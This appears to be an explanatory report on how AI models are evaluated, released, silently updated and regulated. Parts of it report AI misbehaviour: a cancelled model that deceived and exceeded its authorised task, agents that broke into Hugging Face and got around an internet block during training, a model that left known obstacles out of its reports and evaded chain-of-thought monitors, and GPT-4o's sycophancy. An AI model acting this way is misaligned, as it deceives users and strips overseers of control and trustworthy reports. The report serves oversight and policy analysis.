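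This arrangement lets most people use the model while a few test its most dangerous skills. But the testers are defenders with wider access, so their experience can't show how well the public version resists attackers. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't specify which of the testers' results would allow it to expand access or prevent it from doing so.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and it plans to adjust them. A low rate of misuse in the first months would therefore not show that misuse will be low in the later version.

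### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Staging assumes that a developer would stop if the evidence were bad. OpenAI did this in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, it cancelled the release because internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to exceed the authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also used external tools when it was unsafe to do so.

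GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. One could arise because a model trained to keep going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should ask for permission. A test of skill alone might have counted that persistence as an improvement.

The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests can change its decisions even when a launch is only weeks away, but not how many faults the tests miss. The press reports don't include the model's scores or the pass mark.

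Some coverage makes it easy to confuse the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* includes UK AISI's finding that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. UK AISI measured that figure on GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

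OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Passages from the new system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggest that the problem has not fully gone away. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

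OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because the model reported poorly to users. GPT-6.2 may be much better at this than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6. Without comparable scores for all three, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or OpenAI relaxed the standard.

### METR's objection

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that checks before public release come too late for harm that starts inside the company. Testing before release suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can harm other people before anyone buys it. A thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model, working as an agent, could pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly during training.

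METR considers testing before public release probably necessary, but it wants developers to start testing for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. It also calls for better security and monitoring, and for more openness about models that the public hasn't seen.

METR also thinks a developer can undo less than the idea of a reversible release suggests. A company can end public access or internal use, which ends the risks from that use. But once it has trained a model, it has to protect the weights from theft for as long as they exist, even if nobody uses them.

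Events in 2026 supported METR's concern about agents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg. A test before internal use would have come too late for either incident, because a model can cause trouble in training or testing before any employee uses it.

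OpenAI has adopted part of METR's advice. It introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. It also isolates these models more strictly, encrypts their checkpoints and monitors everything they do, including their chains of thought. Encryption and isolation help against theft, which no evaluation can prevent. The Astra system card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have sections on internal deployment, which provide some of the disclosure METR asked for.

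However, a developer can't do all its testing before internal use, because some of the evidence comes from that use. Anthropic, for example, relied on staff experience to judge the research skill of Mythos 5 and, later, Opus 5. A developer could first run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, then let a few employees use the model under close monitoring, and give more employees access as the evidence accumulates. It would have to repeat the short tests whenever employees get a newer checkpoint.

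Testing before internal use matters more for GPT-6.2 Astra because it is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That risk arises largely inside the company, where the model could speed up AI research. OpenAI increased its monitoring and alignment checks in response, but thezvi doubts that these would be enough in the cases that matter most. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. It also showed more awareness of being evaluated, which makes any test before internal use harder to trust.

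## Changes made after release

The fourth premise, that nothing relevant changes after release, is often false for hosted models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update changed the model people were using without changing its name.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort such changes into three layers.

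| Layer | Examples | Can a customer avoid the change by choosing a fixed version? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More post-training, quantization, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) | Yes, if the provider keeps that version fixed |
| System | System prompt, classifiers, retrieval of documents, routing, tools, limits on computation | Often not |
| Surface | Differences between the chat app and the API, or a switch of model during a conversation | Not in the chat app, where the company chooses the version |

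A silent update is a change that materially affects what users experience and that the company doesn't publicly disclose. A company that secretly loosens a safety classifier has made a silent update, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

### Pinned snapshots and aliases

A business that uses a model through an API names the model in every request. Some names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, are meant to refer to one fixed version, called a pinned snapshot. Others, such as gpt-5, are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version at any time.

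DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. According to the companies' documentation, Google's auto-updated Gemini aliases always point to the latest stable model, and Anthropic's aliases "update over time". A business that tested its product on an alias in spring could be running a model it had not tested by autumn, without changing its own code.

Customers who use an alias get improvements without doing anything. A cautious business would instead pin a snapshot, test the next one when it comes out, and then switch. It can't put off switching forever, because providers retire old snapshots. Even while a snapshot is pinned, the provider may still change the classifiers and other software it runs around the weights.

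### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

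The update changed the weights. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes related to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

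OpenAI ran four kinds of test before launch. The results of its standard tests of skill and chat behaviour were generally good, and its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check their impression, and it decided to trust the users' reactions.

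The A/B test had much the same weakness as the training. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them. A test with more users would have measured the model's popularity more precisely, but it would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to explain even subtle updates, and to block a launch over problems such as sycophancy or deception even when the A/B test results are good.

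### Updates that OpenAI retested

OpenAI now publishes test results for some updates that keep a model's name. It reran many of its safety tests on the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 and published the results in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new Sol did significantly worse than the latest version of GPT-5.5 Instant, one of the models it replaced. OpenAI found no increase in bad responses during experiments with real users, so it launched the model and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

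As with GPT-4o, OpenAI launched despite a warning from its other tests. The decision was easier to defend this time because the live experiments tested for undesirable responses and OpenAI disclosed that the results conflicted. But the simulated users were designed to be difficult, and a small live experiment may include few people like them.

A fully public update can also make old test results out of date. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the main model for free ChatGPT users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its length-adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on OpenAI's mental-health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68.

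The new version's mental-health score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score had a similar standard error, a drop that large would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

### Grok, July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, misbehaved after a change to its instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to other code brought back a set of old instructions for interpreting posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

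xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. It then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see what each one does, and traced the problem to three lines that Willison (2025) quotes from its explanation. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. These lines caused Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech that was already in the thread.

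Instructions to match someone's tone become dangerous when the tone is hateful, so a useful test has to include hostile threads. A test with only polite messages would probably have found nothing wrong. In its explanation, xAI describes the experiments it ran afterwards but doesn't mention testing these instructions beforehand.

Even a careful test of the intended prompt could have missed the fault, because the old instructions came in through a different part of the code. To catch it, xAI would have needed to check the complete prompt the live system was sending to the model. The company has since removed the old code and published Grok's system prompt. Outsiders can now read the intended instructions, but they can't confirm that the live system uses only those.

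### Claude, August and September 2025

Three faults in the software that runs Claude made its answers worse for some users in the late summer of 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, it reached 16% in the worst hour.
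- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally made very unlikely words likely. Someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer.
- A change to how Claude picks each word, also in late August, exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration. An earlier workaround had been masking the bug, and Anthropic removed it because it thought it had fixed the cause.

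Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases. These checks didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic began investigating in late August because users complained. Its privacy rules slowed the search, because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't reported.

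A fault like the first one can be hard to detect when it affects few requests. Suppose Claude normally fails on 5% of requests, but on 15% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 5.08%. By the formula used for the Penda trial, detecting that increase would take about 1.2 million requests in each group. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 6.6%, and about 3,400 requests in each group would be enough.

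The fault also affected people unevenly, which the average does not show. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than 1 in 250,000 requests, so a customer who tested Sonnet 4 there would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

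Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems and had developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

### Claude Code, spring 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026 with changes to Claude Code itself, which it explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Date of change | What Anthropic changed | Effect | Fixed or reversed |
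|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default effort from high to medium, to reduce delays | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Cleared the model's old reasoning when a user returned after an hour; a bug then cleared it on every turn | The model became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | Told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer | Coding got worse | 20 April |

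The API was unaffected, so anyone testing Claude Opus 4.6 there would have found nothing wrong with the model while Claude Code users were complaining about it. Anthropic explained the first change in the product, so it was not a silent update.

The bug in the second change got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own employees. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the cause only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

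Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly on each model. It also wants more staff to use the exact build the public uses. Experience with a different build provides less evidence about the product customers have.

### The Silent Updates study

In all these cases, outsiders know what changed because the company explained it. Abraham and Bucknall examined how much an outsider could learn from a provider's ordinary documents and API. They scored nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, safety reports and the retirement of old models. They also scored seven hosts, services that run models for customers, on four separate questions.

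The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Abraham and Bucknall call Cohere the highest scorer, but it ranked first only by percentage of the points it could earn, since two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models version names or dates | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
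| Documents a version name that stays fixed | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1, partly |
| Lets an outsider match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 |

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. But some of the card's dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several snapshots, including ones without safeguards. The same is true of the card for Opus 5.

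OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives detailed safety results for two models, labeled gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the system card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results, so someone who wanted to check a safety score wouldn't know which version to test. Chatbot users can't tell which snapshot they are using, because none of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses this.

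Eight of the nine companies keep a change log, but they use it mostly to announce new models and prices, and only two flag changes that affect safety. Either three or four companies describe changes in behaviour by version; the study's text and its scorecard give different counts.

### The same model on different hosts

A model can also differ from one host to another. By default, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Compressing a model's weights to a lower precision can also change its behaviour, but only one of seven hosts, Together AI, published the precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (MXFP4). Groq, for example, runs the same weights without disclosing the precision.

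Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service scheduled the model's retirement for 10 September. A fault discovered between those dates could affect Bedrock users even though the model's developer no longer offers it.

### Restrictions on benchmarking

A company's terms may forbid outsiders from testing its model independently. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit it explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict using their services to build competing products. That restriction could plausibly be read to cover benchmarking, so the count depends partly on interpretation. Academics have less reason to worry about it than rival companies do.

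In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Customers who use a model through a hosting company may also have to follow the host's terms. Together AI, for example, also prohibits benchmarking.

### How far the study goes

One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies again, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. The study also covers only public evidence, so a company that keeps an internal record of every version could still score zero on a question if outsiders can't see the record.

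The study measures disclosure and doesn't count silent updates, so it can't show whether a company with 20 points makes them more or less often than one with 15. Its finding that no outsider can match a served model to its evaluation is better supported, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples and listed the cases that came close.

### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can still look for changes by sending a model the same prompts at different times and comparing its answers. They need to compare a collection of answers from each time, because a model's answers are usually partly random and may differ even if the model hasn't changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this.

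Suppose someone asks a model for a three-word weather forecast, twice in March and twice in May. The March answers are "Rain is likely" and "Rain is possible". The May answers are "Showers are likely" and "Showers are possible". The test compares two answers and counts the positions where their words match.

The two March answers match in two positions, and so do the two May answers. A March answer and a May answer match in only half a position on average. The test adds the average match within each month and subtracts twice the average match between months:

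2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3

If the model had not changed, answers from different months would be about as similar as answers from the same month, and the result would be close to zero. To find out whether 3 is unusually high, the tester shuffles the answers into two new groups and repeats the calculation. Four answers can form two pairs in three ways, which give 3, 0 and −3. The real grouping has the highest result, but this would happen by chance a third of the time even if the model had not changed. The tester reports a change if the real grouping is in the top 5%, so four answers are too few. With ten answers from each month, there are 92,378 possible groupings, and a real change could reach the top 5%.

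The same method can compare a host's copy of an open-weight model with the original weights. In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each with a Wikipedia passage to continue, and about ten answers per prompt. The median chance of detecting a change was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-written). The test was much less likely to detect a mild reduction to 16-bit precision. It detected a small amount of fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested on Wikipedia text.

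They then tested 31 copies of four Llama models on commercial services in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5% false alarm rate, one or two would be expected to fail even if all 31 were faithful copies, so chance can't explain most of the failures. Some copies differed from the original more than a completely different model would have.

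### When noise looks like a change

Random variation can mislead people who compare answers informally. If a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and someone makes the request ten times, there is a 35% chance that it refuses every time and a 7% chance that it refuses seven times or fewer. Someone who saw ten refusals in March and seven in May might conclude that the company had loosened its safeguards, even if nothing had changed.

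Repeating a proper test creates a similar problem. A tester who checks an unchanged model every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month (1 − 0.95³⁰). Using a stricter limit for daily checks and confirming any alarm with new samples can reduce this risk.

Some differences are real but harmless. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that two copies of the same model can give quite different answers when services run them with different software. The test may then report a substitution that never happened. They also found that the test's success rate at detecting quantization in smaller models was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is no better than its rate of false alarms. The original study reported 77.4%. A result of "no change detected" is therefore weak evidence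 unless the tester knows how well the test works on that model.

A provider could also evade the test by using a cheaper model for only some requests. Even an accidental fault can be too rare to detect this way. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as with Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, a sample of 250 answers will include about two affected by the fault.

Outsiders don't have a closed model's original weights, so they have to collect its answers before a change happens and compare them with later ones. They also need prompts that the change would affect. A looser weapons classifier, for example, probably wouldn't alter how a model continues a Wikipedia article. If the answers do show a change, they don't show which layer changed or whether the product became less safe. Finding out whether it is less safe requires repeating the safety tests.

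### Fingerprints for versions

One remedy is to give each version a content hash, an identifier calculated from the version's contents. Any change to the file, however small, changes the hash. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already identifies its deployments this way and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this would let an evaluator confirm later that the host is still serving exactly the version they tested.

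A hash works well for catching accidental or undocumented changes, but the customer still has to trust the company that runs the model. That company also supplies the hash, so if it were dishonest, it could show the old hash while running something else. The hash also covers only what the company includes in it. A hash of the weights would not have changed during Grok's 16 hours of bad replies if, as xAI's account suggests, only the instructions had changed.

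A provider could extend the idea by publishing separate hashes of its system prompt and classifiers, without revealing their contents. An auditor with inside access could then run random checks to confirm that the live system matched the hashes.

### Triggers for testing again

Abraham and Bucknall also propose three kinds of trigger that would require a company to act after a change:

- **Capability:** if a benchmark score or refusal rate moves by more than a set amount, or a new dangerous capability appears, the company evaluates the model again in full.
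- **Drift:** if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount, the company updates its documentation.
- **Component:** if the company changes a part of the system such as the prompt, a classifier, routing or tools, it records the change publicly within a set time.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because nobody has to measure behaviour first. It would have covered the new system prompt in Claude Code. It would have helped less with Grok, because a company can't record a change it doesn't know it has made. A drift test on the live system might have caught the Grok change within hours if the test prompts had included hostile threads.

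The GPT-4o update would have been harder to catch. Its results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, so a capability trigger based on those tests might not have fired. A drift trigger might have fired, but it would only have required new documentation, so the sycophantic model could have stayed in use. Drift in a behaviour that affects vulnerable people probably needs a stronger response than new documentation.

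The main objection is that companies can game any fixed threshold. A company might train its model to keep its answers stable on the official prompts while its behaviour changes on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly, or letting approved outsiders use secret ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

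A company could also stay below a threshold by dividing a large change into small ones. If the threshold is 5 points, three updates of 3 points each would pass separately but add up to 9. The rule should therefore compare each update with the last fully evaluated version rather than the previous one. Thresholds also have to allow for noise, or companies will spend time investigating false alarms and may start to ignore real ones.

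Companies can reasonably object that strict rules would delay urgent fixes. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce harm, and a rule requiring full tests first would have left the worse version running for longer. The component trigger avoids this delay because the company can make the change first and report it afterwards.

Outsiders would still need permission to check the results. Abraham and Bucknall therefore recommend a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. They should be allowed to notify it after collecting the model's answers, because a provider that knew about the test in advance could send the testers to a better version of the model.

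## What laws on general-purpose and frontier models require

Abraham and Bucknall's triggers are proposals, but some governments already have rules on when a developer must assess a powerful model. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as models helping with weapons or large-scale hacking. Harms such as wrongly refused benefit claims fall more under product and sector rules, including the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

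| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Voluntary government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Every version that contributes to the risk | New frontier models and "substantially modified" versions | Whichever version the developer provides |
| When? | Before the model goes on the EU market | The developer publishes a report by the day of release | Usually shortly before release |
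| In what configuration? | With the tools expected in use, and at full strength | The developer's own framework decides | The developer and the institute agree on it |
| What change calls for a new assessment? | One that materially undermines the case for release | A "substantial" one, which the developer defines | None |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models on the EU market. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks it creates across the EU. The article does not specify which snapshot of the model to test, or with which tools.

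The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

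The Code's definition of a "model" includes versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A developer has to consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. This covers both the helpful-only model and the product, as well as a "Pro" version if that is the developer's most advanced. The developer may be able to reuse some of the ordinary model's results for the "Pro" version.

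The developer must also write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the system prompt and describe each version on the market, including how its safeguards and risks differ from those of the other versions. It must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers bring out its full abilities, much as Bowen and colleagues recommended.

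The public may learn much less, because developers only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Even with the summary, an outsider may not know which snapshot of the model produced a particular score.

### Timing, and the 20-day guide

A developer that signs the Code must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It doesn't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, which leaves room for testing a near-final checkpoint. But it must include a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that missed some of the model's abilities, and safeguards that people get around. This is the reasoning behind s + g + e < T, but the Code lets the developer set the numbers.

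The full Model Report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must still send an interim report that justifies the release. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the detailed results.

The Code also requires developers to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, whether the evaluators are in-house or independent. This isn't a fixed minimum, and the Code doesn't specify that the period starts when the weights are final, so an evaluator could spend all of it on an early checkpoint.

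Evaluators sometimes get less time than this, even on early checkpoints. METR spent three weeks (about 15 business days) on GPT-5 and two weeks (about 10) on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to miclchen.

### Matching the test to expected use

The Code applies to models, not whole AI systems, but the tests it requires must still account for the surrounding system. Evaluators must try to draw out as much of the model's ability as the attackers they are worried about could. They must also test the model under conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding.

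A developer that plans to sell its model as a coding agent therefore can't test it only in an empty chat window. It must also consider how customers use similar models, if it knows of those uses and can't rule them out for the new model. But it has to do this only for systemic risks. A developer that knows hospitals use its model would have to consider whether that creates such a risk, but the Code wouldn't require it to run a trial of whether patients get the right diagnosis.

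Developers also have to test their safeguards against attacks, and test them more thoroughly when the decision to release depends on them. A model that is safe to release only because its classifier works needs much stronger evidence about that classifier than a low-risk model, which may pass with a weak classifier that has had little testing.

### When a change requires a new assessment in the EU

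A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. The Code's examples include further post-training, extra tools, more computation per answer, new uses, serious incidents and evidence that the original tests don't reflect real-world behaviour. If the developer deliberately makes a change that materially undermines its case, it must complete a new full assessment before the change goes on the market.

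Under the Code, a new tool or a different way of using the model can require a new assessment even if the developer does no more training. But the Code gives no figure for how far a score or refusal rate has to move to change "materially", so two developers could make the same change and reach different conclusions about whether to test again.

The rule also hinders urgent fixes less than a requirement to test every change would. If a developer tightens a classifier overnight because people are getting past it, the change probably strengthens the case for release, so the developer wouldn't have to finish a new assessment before deploying it. The developer may still need to update the report because of the incident that led to the fix.

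It is less clear whether the rule would cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, which came out before the Code. Under the Code, developers must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Flattery does not fit easily into any of these. Developers must also consider other risks, such as those to public mental health, so whether the rule applied would depend on whether OpenAI had identified such a risk as systemic.

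For its most capable models, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, for instance if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. These updates could reveal the combined effect of many small changes that each seemed too minor to report.

### Relying on a similar model

A developer can do less work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. It doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators, publish a summary or send the six-monthly update. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

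- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk;
- the developer knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

Developers use a looser version of this argument when they apply one model's test results to another. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored about 7 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a set of biochemistry problems. That difference is hard to call negligible, but OpenAI could argue that it didn't materially raise the risk.

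The comparison is only as reliable as the evidence about the older model. A model can serve as the reference if it has been through a full assessment under the Code or if it was on the market before the Code was published. In the second case, the developer must know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable, but the model need not have been assessed to the Code's standard. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

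### Companies that modify somebody else's model

A bank or software company that fine-tunes another developer's model may become a provider itself and take on some of these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts the threshold at 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations is at a thousandth of the threshold, so it does not become the provider of a new model. The threshold is easy to apply and spares many small companies from duties meant for the largest developers.

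However, like the compute thresholds in developers' early rules for retesting, this threshold misses changes that need little or no training. Changing a system prompt or removing a classifier takes no training, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Abraham and Bucknall criticise the threshold because it applies mainly to fine-tuning and misses many changes to the system around the model.

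That criticism is fair for companies that build on somebody else's model. It applies less to the original developer, whose duty to test again does not depend on the threshold. A developer that has signed the Code must reassess a model if a new tool materially undermines the case for release, however little computing power the change took.

### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

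The power to evaluate a model matters most here because it lets the Commission compare the product people are using with the Model Report, which outsiders currently can't do. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fines under these powers yet, so it is unclear how strictly it will interpret "materially".

The Code also gives some outside researchers a way to check models after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour that Abraham and Bucknall recommend, but narrower, because the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and doesn't have to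 offer access to "similarly safe" models.

### California's SB 53

California's law relies more on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

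A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report summarises the risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

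SB 53 lets each developer decide in its framework which tests to run and which snapshot and configuration to test. Some developers already had their own rules for retesting, but breaking the framework is now against the law. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The developer must also explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. One company might count any new tool that lets its model act on other computers as substantial, while another might count only further training. The law's wording gives the second company some support, because the law applies to a modified version of a "model" and defines a frontier model by its training. An older California law on training data, described in the bill's digest, instead covers substantial modifications to a "system or service".

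California may not clarify what "substantially modified" means soon. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover "substantially modified", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The definition matters for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released without its own system card in March 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. If Pro has the same weights as the Thinking model, OpenAI could argue that it is neither a new frontier model nor a substantially modified one. Critics could reply that a version that performs much better on biological research is different in the way that matters for catastrophic risk. No public enforcement action appears to have followed, so the question remains open.

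SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. The ban could discourage a developer from presenting an early checkpoint's score as a result for the released model. But a developer that calls a checkpoint "representative" probably has a defence if it reasonably believed it was, even if it was wrong.

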